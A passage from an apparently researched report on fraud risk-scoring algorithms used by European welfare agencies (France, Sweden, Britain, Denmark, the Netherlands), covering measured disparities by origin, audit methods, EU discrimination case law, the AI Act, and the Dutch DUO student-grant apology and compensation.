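The October 2025 study also covered this model. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the same groups were over-represented among the top 5 per cent of scores, including couples of two foreign nationals, mixed couples and households with a non-EU national. As with the student-grant score, the disparity remains even though the model does not use nationality. Biased training data cannot be the only source of such disparities, because this model's data came from random checks. The disparity probably comes from features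 related to low and fluctuating income and to household composition, but the counts by group alone cannot confirm this.

Cnaf defends the model on the grounds that most of the benefits prone to overpayment depend on income, so income inevitably predicts overpayments. It adds that the model targets households with no income less than random selection would, because they have less to declare wrongly. Cnaf (2025) also reported that the new model found more qualifying overpayments, and larger ones, than the old one. According to La Quadrature du Net, Cnaf called its own study unreliable in court. La Quadrature replied that Cnaf's statisticians had covered all recipients, so sampling could not have distorted the figures. This reply is convincing for the old model, because the study counts actual checks as well as scores, but there were no checks to count yet for the new one.

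In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. In October 2025 the French ombudsperson told the court that Cnaf had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. By January 2026 the number of organisations had grown to 25, and they expected a hearing that spring (La Quadrature du Net, *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026). In April 2026 Cnaf confirmed that the new model was in use.

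### Sweden: results of checks without the model

The Swedish social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate among those who claimed pay for days at home with a sick child. It would not disclose how the model worked, but journalists had the results of its checks, the reverse of what Rotterdam released. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of checks made in 2017, based on data that a government inspectorate had gathered for its own review. The data gave the results for parents the model had selected and parents selected at random.

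The model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people with low incomes and people without a university degree. It was also poor at finding men and well-off people who had broken the rules.

The random group makes the last finding possible. For any group, the share of innocent people whom a model selects is:

selection rate × (1 − hit rate) / (1 − misuse rate)

and the share of rule-breakers whom it misses is:

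1 − selection rate × hit rate / misuse rate

The first two rates come from the model's selections, but only a random sample can supply the misuse rate. Suppose a model selects 4 per cent of a group, checks find misuse in 40 per cent of those selected, and 5 per cent of the group misuse the benefit. The model then selects 2.5 per cent of the innocent members and misses 68 per cent of the rule-breakers. Without the misuse rate, an auditor could still estimate the share of innocent members selected fairly well, because dividing 2.4 by 0.95 or 0.97 gives nearly the same result, but could not usefully estimate the share of rule-breakers missed.

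The Swedish data cannot show why the disparity arose. The model might have used foreign background as a feature, or income and education might have acted as proxies for it. The inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected its analysis as flawed. In 2024 the agency again defended the system as lawful and said that no one lost a benefit they were entitled to because they were selected. It stopped using the model in 2025, while the Swedish data protection authority was investigating it.

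### Britain: an agency's own test

The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people with low incomes, and advances are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The department tested its own model in an analysis dated February 2024. The legal charity Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom-of-information request, and the Guardian reported on it that December.

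The department found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected and how often those selections were correct. It blacked out the details, including which age groups and nationalities fared worse, saying they could help fraudsters, so readers cannot tell how large the disparities are.

The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. Government auditors had already noted in 2023 that the department could test only a limited range of characteristics, partly because many claimants skip the optional questions about their background. The finding on nationality reveals little about British citizens from ethnic minorities, and the French figures have the same limitation for French citizens. The department called its continued use of the model reasonable and proportionate, and pointed out that a member of staff always makes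 the final decision.

### Denmark: documents and interviews

Amnesty International's report *Coded Injustice* (2024) concerns Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays Danish pensions, housing benefit and child benefits. The authority and its partners had developed up to 60 models to select people for fraud investigations. Amnesty obtained partly redacted documents about the design of some of these models and interviewed recipients, officials and support organisations. The authority refused to give it full access to the code and data or to cooperate in an audit.

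One model, called "Really Single", estimates whether someone receiving benefits as a single person has a partner, using signs such as unusual living arrangements. Amnesty argues that this disadvantages people whose households differ from the Danish norm, such as multigenerational households. Another model, which uses citizenship as an input, is meant to identify people with strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

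Documents like these can show that a feature exists and what it was for, but Amnesty could not calculate how much the feature changed anyone's chance of an investigation. Its interviews, like those with the Dutch students, describe how people experienced the checks. The argument about multi-generational households is plausible, given how the Dutch manual selection affected students who lived with relatives, but without counts it remains a hypothesis. The authority replied that its use of data had a legal basis, and disputed that citizenship reveals a person's ethnic origin.

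### A model that used nationality directly

The Dutch childcare-benefits model, which the tax authorities used to select applications for manual review, included nationality itself rather than a proxy for it. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality data. By then they had abandoned the model. Braun and colleagues note that the model was also criticised for using income, and that its part in the wider childcare-benefits scandal remains unclear.

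For this score, the list of features is enough to show unequal treatment, which took years to establish for the student-grant score. If non-Dutch nationality raises the score, two applicants who are otherwise alike get different scores because of it, and nobody needs population statistics to show this. The list does not show how many people the feature affected, or whether other features, such as income, raised the scores of Dutch citizens with a migration background.

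### The same kinds of feature in very different scores

Features about language, housing, household type and income come up repeatedly. Language is the most closely linked to origin, and Rotterdam's score used about 20 language features. The housing features include the distance in DUO's rule, neighbourhood and flatmates in Rotterdam, and living arrangements in Denmark. Household type raised the scores of parents in Rotterdam and of many single parents in France. Low or irregular income affected scores in France and Rotterdam, and seems to have done so in Sweden.

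Income is the hardest feature to remove because eligibility for most of these benefits depends on it. Language does not determine the size of a benefit, though Dutch welfare law requires recipients to learn Dutch. Cnaf keeps a sensitive feature only if the benefit rules explain its link to overpayments. That practice would probably have excluded most of Rotterdam's language features. It would not have settled whether DUO should keep its distance feature, since the grant depends on whether a student lives with their parents.

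The number of features does not determine the size of the disparity. DUO's very-high category contained 6.7 per cent of recipients in 2014, and students with a non-European migration background were 2.7 times as likely as everyone else to be in it. In France, households of foreign adults were 3.0 times as likely as others to be in the top 5 per cent of scores. The groups differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but DUO's rule, which has three features, produced nearly as large a disparity as the French fitted statistical model. DUO's more familiar ratio of 2.0 is not comparable with the French figure, because it covers the top 17 per cent.

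Complexity makes the cause of a disparity harder to trace. A student could work out the student-grant score on paper and see that a shorter distance had raised it. In the French model, each feature has one published odds ratio. In Rotterdam, the effect of a feature depended on all the others, so the journalists could measure only average effects across the people in their data. A complex model is also harder to repair. If Rotterdam had removed language and retrained the model, part of language's influence could have shifted to neighbourhood or to caseworkers' estimates of how soon someone would find a job, which were correlated with language skills.

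Simplicity does not make a risk score safe, however. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a Dutch municipal fraud scorecard calculated in a spreadsheet. Municipalities were supposed to phase it out in 2020, but some kept using the same calculation inside another program.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Case | Material | Result closest to ethnic origin | Shows a disparity between groups? | Shows which features cause it? | Status |
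|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-grant score | Full rule; counts by actual origin | Rated high risk 2.0 times as often | Yes | Partly | Ended 2023 |
| Rotterdam | Full model; training data without outcomes | Poor Dutch: high risk 2.2 times as often | Yes, for recorded features | Yes, for scores | Stopped 2021 |
| France, old model | Older code; Cnaf's counts | Foreign households: checked 3.6 times as often | Yes, by nationality | No, current code was secret | Replaced January 2026 |
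| France, new model | Published code; Cnaf's counts | Some foreign households over-represented in top scores | Yes, by nationality | Not yet, but it could | In use in April 2026 |
| Sweden | Results of model-based and random checks | Foreign background over-selected | Yes, including errors | No | Withdrawn 2025 |
| Britain | Department's own test, partly blacked out | Significant disparity by nationality | Yes, without its size | No | In use at the time of disclosure |
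| Denmark | Design documents; interviews | Citizenship and foreign ties used as features | No | No, only which features exist | In use at the time of the report |
| Childcare benefits | List of features | Non-Dutch nationality used directly | Not its size | Yes, for unequal treatment | Abandoned |

An auditor can measure a disparity without the model, using everyone's group and their score or selection. To find the cause, the auditor needs the model and the features of real people, and can then change one feature at a time. Rotterdam's release allowed auditors to look for causes but not to measure disparities by origin. In Sweden, auditors could measure disparities but not find their causes.

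Neither kind of finding shows whether a group breaks the rules more often. To test that, an auditor also needs the results of random checks. Cnaf holds all the material required: the code, the features of every household, nationality data, and the results of thousands of random checks. It plans to monitor over-representation in the actual checks by nationality and six other characteristics, and to share the figures with its ethics committee.

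## When a proxy effect counts as unlawful discrimination

Under European law, a rule that affects one ethnic group more than another is unlawful only if whoever applies it cannot justify it. Counts by origin, like those for the student-grant score, are therefore only the start of a legal case, and the outcome depends mostly on the agency's reasons for using the score.

### The European test

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in several areas, including education and social protection. Amnesty International counts student grants as social protection for this purpose. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act contains the corresponding national rules, and the European Convention on Human Rights has its own prohibition. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the directive, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg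 interprets the Convention. Judges in both courts work through much the same questions:

1. Does the rule itself refer to ethnic origin? If so, the discrimination is direct, and for public benefits the directive offers no general way to justify it.
2. If the rule is neutral, does it put people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others?
3. Does the rule serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud?
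4. Is the rule appropriate, meaning that it really helps to achieve the aim?
5. Is the rule necessary? It isn't if a milder one would do, or if the harm is out of proportion to the benefit.

Objective justification consists of aim, appropriateness and necessity. When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives opinions on discrimination complaints, applies this part of the test, it expects the organisation itself to have weighed its aim against the interests that the rule harms (Loof, 2024, *‘Toeslagenschandaal’ en ‘DUO-debacle’*).

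Indirect discrimination does not require intent. A complainant must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the organisation must then prove that it had a justification. An agency that never collected evidence for its criteria will therefore have difficulty justifying them once the counts by origin are known.

### How courts have used statistics

The EU Court developed its approach to statistics mainly in cases about part-time work. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years. The Court held that this rule was indirect sex discrimination if it affected far more women than men, unless the store could show that the rule was an appropriate and necessary way to meet a real need.

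*Elbal Moreno* (2012) concerned a cleaner who had worked four hours a week for 18 years. Spain required 15 years of contributions for a state pension and counted part-time work in proportion to the hours, so it credited her with less than three years. According to the Spanish court that referred the case, she would have had to work for 100 years to qualify for a pension of €112.93 a month. At least 80 per cent of part-time workers in Spain were women, and the EU Court found no sign that excluding people like her was necessary to protect the pension system. Holstege and colleagues cite the case as an example of a proxy, although they describe the pension as occupational.

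The meaning of the 80 per cent figure depends on how large the group is, and the figure is not a threshold. If women made up 45 per cent of Spanish workers, part-time work was about five times as common among women as among men. Among the students DUO's caseworkers picked in 2014, 63 per cent had a non-European migration background. That share is lower than 80 per cent, but because the group was small, its members were about six times as likely to be selected as other recipients.

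In *Seymour-Smith* (1999) the Court considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met that condition. The Court did not think this showed a considerable difference, but added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it lasted for a long time.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Eighteen Roma children from Ostrava complained that they had been sent to special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. According to figures their lawyers collected from the schools, 50.3 per cent of Roma pupils attended special schools, compared with 1.8 per cent of other pupils. The judges accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable but found that they showed a clear trend,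 which the Czech government then failed to justify.

The choice between comparing the people a rule affects and the people it spares can change the result:

| Case | Group affected | Others affected | Ratio of those affected | Ratio of those spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seymour-Smith*: excluded by the two-year rule | 31.1% | 22.6% | 1.4 | 0.89 |
| Student-grant score, 2014: rated high or very high risk | 28.1% | 14.1% | 2.0 | 0.84 |
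| Student-grant checks, 2014: picked for a visit | 3.7% | 0.6% | about 6 | 0.97 |
| *D.H.*: placed in a special school | 50.3% | 1.8% | 28 | 0.51 |

The caseworkers' selection is far more unequal than the score if we compare the share of each group that was affected. If we compare the shares that were not affected, it looks like the least unequal item in the table, because 96 per cent of one group and 99 per cent of the other never got a visit. Comparing the shares affected makes more sense for checks that reach few people, since almost everyone is left unchecked whatever the agency does.

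### Ethnic proxies in *CHEZ* and *Jyske Finans*

CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company, hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in districts where mostly Roma lived, and at about 1.70 metres elsewhere. It said it did this because residents tampered with meters and tapped the network. A shopkeeper in one of the districts, who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

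The EU Court ruled in 2015 that she could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but gave guidance. The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. One sign was that the company blamed Roma for most of the tampering without offering evidence. If the practice was only indirect discrimination, preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but treating a whole district as suspect was offensive and stigmatising, and seemed disproportionate.

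Two years later the Court took a narrower view in *Jyske Finans*. A Danish credit company had asked a borrower, who was a Danish citizen, for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court held that country of birth alone does not determine ethnic origin, which depends on several factors together, such as language, religion and culture. It also found no indirect discrimination, because the requirement disadvantaged people born outside the EU in general rather than any particular ethnic group.

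The Dutch statistics may not meet a strict reading of *Jyske Finans*, which would require separate figures for each group. The category "non-European migration background" is based on countries of birth and combines students with Turkish, Surinamese and Indonesian parents, and the published tables on the student-grant score don't separate them. There are good answers to this objection. The UN convention against racial discrimination, which binds the Netherlands, covers descent and national origin as well as ethnic origin. Statistics Netherlands could also produce separate counts for the larger groups.

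A Danish housing law that singled out areas with many "non-Western" immigrants and descendants raised the same problem. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the EU Court on the case, concluded in February 2025 that such a mixed category could still be based on ethnic origin. That December, the Court left the final assessment to the Danish court.

### "Very weighty reasons"

The Strasbourg court is stricter about race and ethnic origin than about most other grounds. It accepts a difference in treatment only for "very weighty reasons", even when the rule is neutral. In *Biao v. Denmark* (2016), couples had to show close ties to Denmark before a foreign spouse could join a Danish one, unless the Danish spouse had been a citizen for at least 28 years. The exemption mainly benefited people of Danish descent, and the court found no sufficiently weighty reason for it unrelated to ethnic origin.

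The European Court of Human Rights accepts no justification for a difference in treatment based "exclusively or to a decisive extent" on ethnic origin. It established this in *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), which concerned a Chechen man turned back at a checkpoint. In 2023, in a case brought by Amnesty International, the appeal court in The Hague similarly held that the Dutch border police could not use race as a criterion in risk profiling, even in combination with other criteria.

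Amnesty International argues that a risk profile with a disparate effect by race is "highly unlikely" ever to pass the test, but that may be too strong for neutral criteria. Loof points to opinions that the Institute for Human Rights gave in 2023 and 2024 on complaints from parents in the childcare-benefits scandal. (Loof chaired the panel in three of the four cases.) The institute considered the selection criteria for checks justified, because a check only required a parent to supply information. It found indirect discrimination in the later recovery of payments, when the tax authorities reclaimed whole advances over small errors and affected parents of foreign descent far more often.

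### The student-grant score under the test

The student-grant score was neutral in form, and preventing misuse of public money is a legitimate aim. In 2014 the score clearly put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage. In 2019 the score as a whole no longer did, but the caseworkers' choices still did, so whether there was a disadvantage depends on which practice a judge examines. The minister avoided this difficulty in a letter to parliament by treating the score and the caseworkers' choices as a single selection process (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024).

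#### The best defence of the criteria

A defender of the score could start with the reasoning behind its criteria, which Loof considers not entirely illogical. For example, there are vocational and HBO institutions all over the country, so their students need to move less often than university students.

The results also seem to support DUO. The ministry told Amnesty International that risk profiling seemed about ten times as effective as random selection, based on the hit rates of DUO's checks and of the random samples. DUO found misuse in only 0.54 per cent of random checks since the summer of 2023, although it had also begun to let students supply information after a visit, which probably lowered the figure.

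Based on the 2014 figures, DUO had to check about 28 randomly chosen students to find one case of misuse, but only two or three of those its caseworkers picked. A less discriminatory rule could therefore mean more visits to students who have done nothing wrong. A defender could also cite the childcare opinions, in which the institute accepted that selecting people for a check did little harm in itself.

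#### Where the defence fails

A high hit rate for the whole process does not justify each criterion. In a letter, the minister concluded from the random samples that age and education type were neither suitable nor necessary for predicting misuse. The minister accepted that distance had some predictive value, but only in certain bands and for HBO and WO students. Loof adds that an unusual living situation is not necessarily a sign of misuse.

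DUO did not have better evidence when it introduced the rule. According to Amnesty International, the minister told parliament in 2011 that checks based on the profile had found misuse at 41 per cent of 2,000 addresses, up from 28 per cent of 1,000 addresses in a pilot the year before. This showed that the selection had improved, but the minister did not compare either figure with the results of random checks. In *Seymour-Smith* the EU Court said that mere generalisations about what a measure can achieve are not enough to justify it. The "experience" and "common sense" the designers relied on would be hard to defend under that standard.

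The rule also fails the necessity test. DUO could have dropped education and age, or asked students for documents before sending inspectors. There is no sign that it compared these options. Loof regards DUO's failure to weigh the interests involved as a central problem. DUO could not weigh a disadvantage it did not know about, and Loof finds its ignorance understandable, given how much material PwC needed to detect the effect. But the project's papers from 2010 contained warnings about students with surnames that did not sound Dutch, so the designers had reason to check for the effect.

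The comparison with childcare benefits fails because inspectors came into students' homes and, as Amnesty International argues, DUO's burden of proof was so light that being selected in itself increased the risk of a wrong accusation. Amnesty's other objection, that most of the students DUO checked were not found to be misusing the grant, is less convincing because random checks find misuse far less often.

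The use of distance for HBO and WO students in 2014 is the part of the score that comes closest to passing, because misuse was clearly more common among those living within 5 km of their parents. A rule that used distance only for these students might have been appropriate. DUO would still have had to show that the benefit outweighed the unequal burden, and it would probably have failed under the "very weighty reasons" standard.

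### What the court and the data protection authority decided

For years, judges reviewed what inspectors had found at a student's address without examining why DUO had sent them there. Mohammed, the taxi driver who cared for his grandmother, brought two cases. The court let DUO reclaim €1,269.60 because it was plausible that he did not live at the address. It annulled the €634.80 fine because a punishment requires stronger proof, and the same neighbours' statements were not enough. Amnesty International found no sign that any court had actively investigated possible discrimination in the selection before October 2024.

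On 29 October 2024 the district court of Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection process was indirectly discriminatory, and refused to consider the evidence. DUO had nothing else to support its decision, so the court annulled the decision. The court did not establish where the student had lived.

The Dutch data protection authority published its conclusions in November. According to the Dutch technology news site Computable, the authority found no objective justification for the criteria and found that the score had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. The authority does not enforce the equality directives, but it could act because discriminatory processing of personal data is unlawful under the GDPR.

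Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that any other unjustified distinction between people "is just as much discrimination and therefore prohibited", according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). That broad view fits the Dutch constitution, which forbids discrimination on any ground, better than the Equal Treatment Act, which lists specific grounds.

Loof had already objected to this way of arguing before the report came out. The minister had apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, and Wolfsen had spoken of discriminatory algorithms all over government that July, but neither had applied the justification test. PwC and Algorithm Audit had measured the unequal effects but left the legal question open. Amnesty International makes a similar criticism of the authority's final report, saying it still lacks a full test of each criterion.

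Loof is right that a disparity and an apology do not prove unlawful discrimination. A full test would probably have led to the same result here, because DUO had to prove the justification and had no validation, evaluation or weighing of interests to present. The minister gave these reasons in November 2024. But without a worked-out test, other agencies have little guidance on how much evidence would have been enough.

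### Can a proxy amount to direct discrimination?

If a proxy is close enough to a protected characteristic, using it may count as direct discrimination, and then the agency's hit rate no longer matters. The EU Court ruled in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. Only women can be refused a job for this reason, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time.

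Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers too readily classify biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. They say that an algorithm can discriminate directly without anyone intending it, either because it uses a criterion that is inseparable from a protected characteristic or because it reproduces biased human decisions. One of their examples is a recruitment tool, since abandoned by Amazon, that had learned from past hiring to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Treating such a tool as indirect discrimination would allow the company to defend it on business grounds.

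Janneke Gerards and Raphaële Xenidis warned in a 2021 report for the European Commission that if lawyers treated all algorithmic discrimination as indirect, the open-ended justification test would replace the much narrower exceptions for direct discrimination.

On a narrower view, using a criterion is direct discrimination only if the criterion refers to the protected ground itself. Loof reads the usual definition of ethnic profiling this way. The main argument for this view is that most proxies are imperfect and many have legitimate uses. If a moderate correlation with the protected ground were enough, an agency could not use income, housing or education even where the benefit rules depend on them, and the second question in the European test would have little purpose.

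The score's features are too loosely tied to origin for their use to be direct discrimination under the *Dekker* approach. Even in MBO 1-2, fewer than two-thirds of students had a non-European migration background in 2014.

The approach in *CHEZ*, which looks at the reasons for a practice, is harder to dismiss for the manual selection because of what interviewees told PwC about deterring the minority group. If a court found that DUO had kept its selection method partly to deter that group, it could call this direct discrimination. However, no written instruction supports the interviewees' account, and nobody has tested the point in court.

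### Education type and age as grounds of their own

Scoring students by education type put those with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage, but a student of Dutch descent in MBO 2 (vocational education) also received more risk points than a university student. Whether that is unlawful in itself depends on which law applies. The government pointed out in written answers to members of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Stultiens, Tseggai en Kathmann*, 2024) that the Equal Treatment Act does not list education type as a protected ground.

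The act also generally offers little protection against government decisions. Bamenga and Soepboer (2024), in *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Soepboer*, noted that it exempts unilateral government action, so people cannot take complaints about such action to the Institute for Human Rights. Complaints about racial discrimination in social protection are an exception, which is why the institute could judge the childcare cases. A student who complained only about the education factor could not have gone to the institute.

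Amnesty International relies on other laws. The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights protects people against discrimination based on their "economic and social situation", and the Dutch constitution has an open list of prohibited grounds. In 2022 the education minister said that the constitution forbids discrimination by level of education. Amnesty International argues that MBO students are a disadvantaged group in income, health and political representation, and that a higher score implies they are less honest. It considers this stigma serious enough to rule out any justification.

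The argument has weaknesses. Type of education is only a rough indicator of social class, and the Strasbourg court has not yet explicitly recognised socio-economic status as a protected ground. Judges probably would not apply the "very weighty reasons" standard to it either. Under an ordinary test, better evidence might justify the criterion.

Both sides nevertheless agree that the education factor in the student-grant score was unjustified. The government said the statistical link with misuse was too weak, and that DUO would use education type again only if it was relevant and a specific type of education had a causal link to the risk of fraud. A causal link is a stricter requirement than a significant difference in a random sample. Amnesty International would reject the factor even if a large sample showed that MBO students misused the grant more often. In August 2024 the Institute for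 Human Rights advised that there was reason to protect people against discrimination by level of education in the supply of goods and services.

The score openly used age, which is a protected characteristic. But the EU directive and the Dutch law on age discrimination cover only employment. A student could still invoke the constitution or the Convention, which require a reasonable justification for treating people differently by age, and the random samples did not provide one.

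### Whether the AI Act covers a hand-written rule

DUO's score almost certainly falls outside the EU's AI Act, because people wrote the rule, while an AI system in the legal sense infers from its input how to produce an output. This distinction appears in the act's preamble and in guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025. The act's ban on certain forms of social scoring does not apply either, because it covers only AI systems. Amnesty International considered it unclear in 2024 whether an algorithm like DUO's was an "AI system" under the act. Holstege and colleagues list the act among the laws that prohibit this kind of profiling, but do not explain why.

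No document records how DUO derived the weights from its data on 934 students. If a statistical program fitted them, the score would be a little more like the French logistic regression and less like a rule written entirely by hand.

A machine-learning successor would face much heavier requirements. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that public authorities use to assess who is entitled to benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

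Equality law and the GDPR apply regardless of the technique. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions that have significant effects and lack meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court ruled that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if others rely heavily on the score. Amnesty International found too little information to say whether DUO's practice complied. DUO's caseworkers often departed from the ranking, which makes a breach less likely.

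### Apology, repayment and damages

The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised on behalf of the government on 1 March 2024. In a debate about three weeks later, members of parliament asked him who the apology covered (Tweede Kamer, *Fraudebestrijding door DUO*, 2024). Sandra Beckerman of the Socialist Party understood him to be apologising for the process and the over-representation of certain groups, but not to people DUO had wrongly accused. The ministry later told Amnesty International that the apology also covered MBO students and young students.

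In April, about 5,000 former and current students whose details DUO could still use received a personal letter of apology with an invitation to talk. Only 83 came to the eleven meetings. Some told officials that they had felt defenceless, though they understood why DUO carried out checks.

On 11 November 2024 Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, announced that DUO would cancel every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. He expected this to affect 10,000 students. About 80 cases were still before the courts, and 23 students with closed cases had asked DUO to reconsider. Bruins expected DUO to lose all of these for the same reason as in Overijssel, and did not want students to have to sue first.

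The decision also benefits students who had misused the grant, an outcome Bruins called socially undesirable. Once DUO had to disregard the visits, it had no other evidence to distinguish these students from those it had wrongly accused. The reversal also covers students of Dutch descent, which is consistent with *CHEZ*, where someone outside the disadvantaged group could complain because the same measure had harmed her.

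The reversal had a budget of €61 million, which some accounts describe as compensation. Just over €47 million of it, or about €4,700 per student, was for cancelling fines and returning money, and €14 million was for carrying out the work. The budget did not include damages for stress, debts or interrupted studies.

DUO began the repayments in September 2025. In April 2026 the government accepted that the state was liable for damage as well, in a letter from the new minister, Rianne Letschert, published as Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). The letter says that the decisions violated the ban on discrimination and the GDPR, and that the home visits violated students' privacy. It sets out these offers:

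| Students | Number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, no fine or repayment demand | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited and fined or told to repay | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus statutory interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited in the pilots of 2009 to 2012 | At most 4,000 | The same amounts, but students must come forward themselves |

Students who accept the standard amount give up any further claim. Those who choose an individual assessment lose the right to the standard offer, have to prove their losses and may end up with less. The government has set aside €4 million for independent legal help. A student's past misuse of the grant may still count in an individual assessment but does not affect the standard offer.

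The government expects the damages scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, on top of the €61 million. Some students doubted that DUO could judge claims against itself objectively, but the minister left the work with DUO so that it could combine the damages with the repayments. The plan was to start paying damages after the summer of 2026, beginning with students who had been fined or told to repay. The government expects DUO to finish the repayments in 2028 and the last individual claims in 2030.

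## Whether to repair, restrict or end risk scoring

DUO has chosen students for checks at random since it stopped using the score in June 2023. The minister wrote in the government's March 2024 letter to parliament, *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* (Ministerie van OCW), that every student with the out-of-home grant now has an equal chance of a check. According to Amnesty International, the minister announced plans for a new risk-based method at the same time as the apology. Ministerie van OCW (2026) told parliament on 2 April that it and DUO were working on a new control process.

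Two weeks later, in *Motie van het lid Ergin*, the member of parliament Ergin (2026) asked the government to have the new approach tested externally for proportionality, bias and discrimination before DUO introduced it. By early June the education minister, Rianne Letschert, had promised an independent review. On 16 June Letschert (2026) sent parliament a behavioural study of improper use of the grant and a study of how the ministry uses indicators related to people's origin. DUO was still developing the new system that month.

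### Repairing the score

Dutch courts accept risk profiling in principle. Algorithm Audit cites the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest court for benefit cases, which has allowed it on condition that the distinctions are suitable, necessary and proportionate. The foundation considers some distinction between students to be the purpose of a profile, so its advice to DUO concerns which distinctions to make and how to support them:

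- Before building a profile, DUO should write down which distinctions it finds acceptable. Some may be legal but still undesirable, such as education level.
- DUO should justify every feature with figures from a random sample larger than those of 2014 and 2017.
- The score should sort students into two risk categories instead of six.
- No criterion should count in more than one step.
- DUO should keep a list of its algorithms, validate each one and record who decides about them.

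Even a partial repair would have greatly reduced the disparity in 2014. If DUO had drawn its 3,180 students at random from those the score rated high or very high risk, instead of letting caseworkers choose, the ratio for visits would have been 2.0 rather than about six. The hit rate would also have fallen, from 44 per cent of completed checks to roughly 14 per cent.

DUO could also calculate the disparity of a simple rule before it visits anyone. The counts from Statistics Netherlands would let it work out the selection rates for any new version. It would have to repeat the calculation regularly, because the ratio for an unchanged rule fell from 2.0 to 0.95 between 2014 and 2019.

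The features are harder to justify. Distance was the only one of the old score's three features with real support in the random samples, and only among HBO and WO students. A rule based on distance alone would still disproportionately affect students with a non-European migration background, who were more than 2.5 times as likely as others to live at a different postcode from their parents but within 1 km of them.

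The larger sample that Algorithm Audit recommends may now have to be very large, because random checks since mid-2023 have found a misuse rate of only 0.54 per cent. If the rate is 0.5 per cent in one group and 1 per cent in another, an auditor would need to check about 3,700 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Those 7,400 checks would far exceed the 1,500 to 4,000 visits a year that the agency made under the old system.

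### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a risk score that was fair from the start. Its Smart Check model screened welfare applications and flagged those to investigate, a job caseworkers had done until then. An investigation can involve bank statements, an interview or a home visit. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story from MIT Technology Review, reports that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

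#### The features and the training data

The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets, and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which were a likely proxy for ethnic origin. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so staff can see how much each feature contributed to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

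The weak point was the training data from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants in practice. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on interpretation, so the model could reproduce caseworkers' suspicions, as Rotterdam's could.

#### Four ways to measure the same bias

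Lighthouse Reports sent the city tests to run on its own data, because privacy law prevented it from sharing records on individuals. The results for the original model show how much depends on the measure:

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
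| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in the first three rows and better in the last. The city chose to equalise the figures in the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last row as a standard because it thought this measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The figures also imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones were worth investigating, according to the labels. This difference limits what any model can achieve. For each group:

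FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [w / (1 − w)] × TPR

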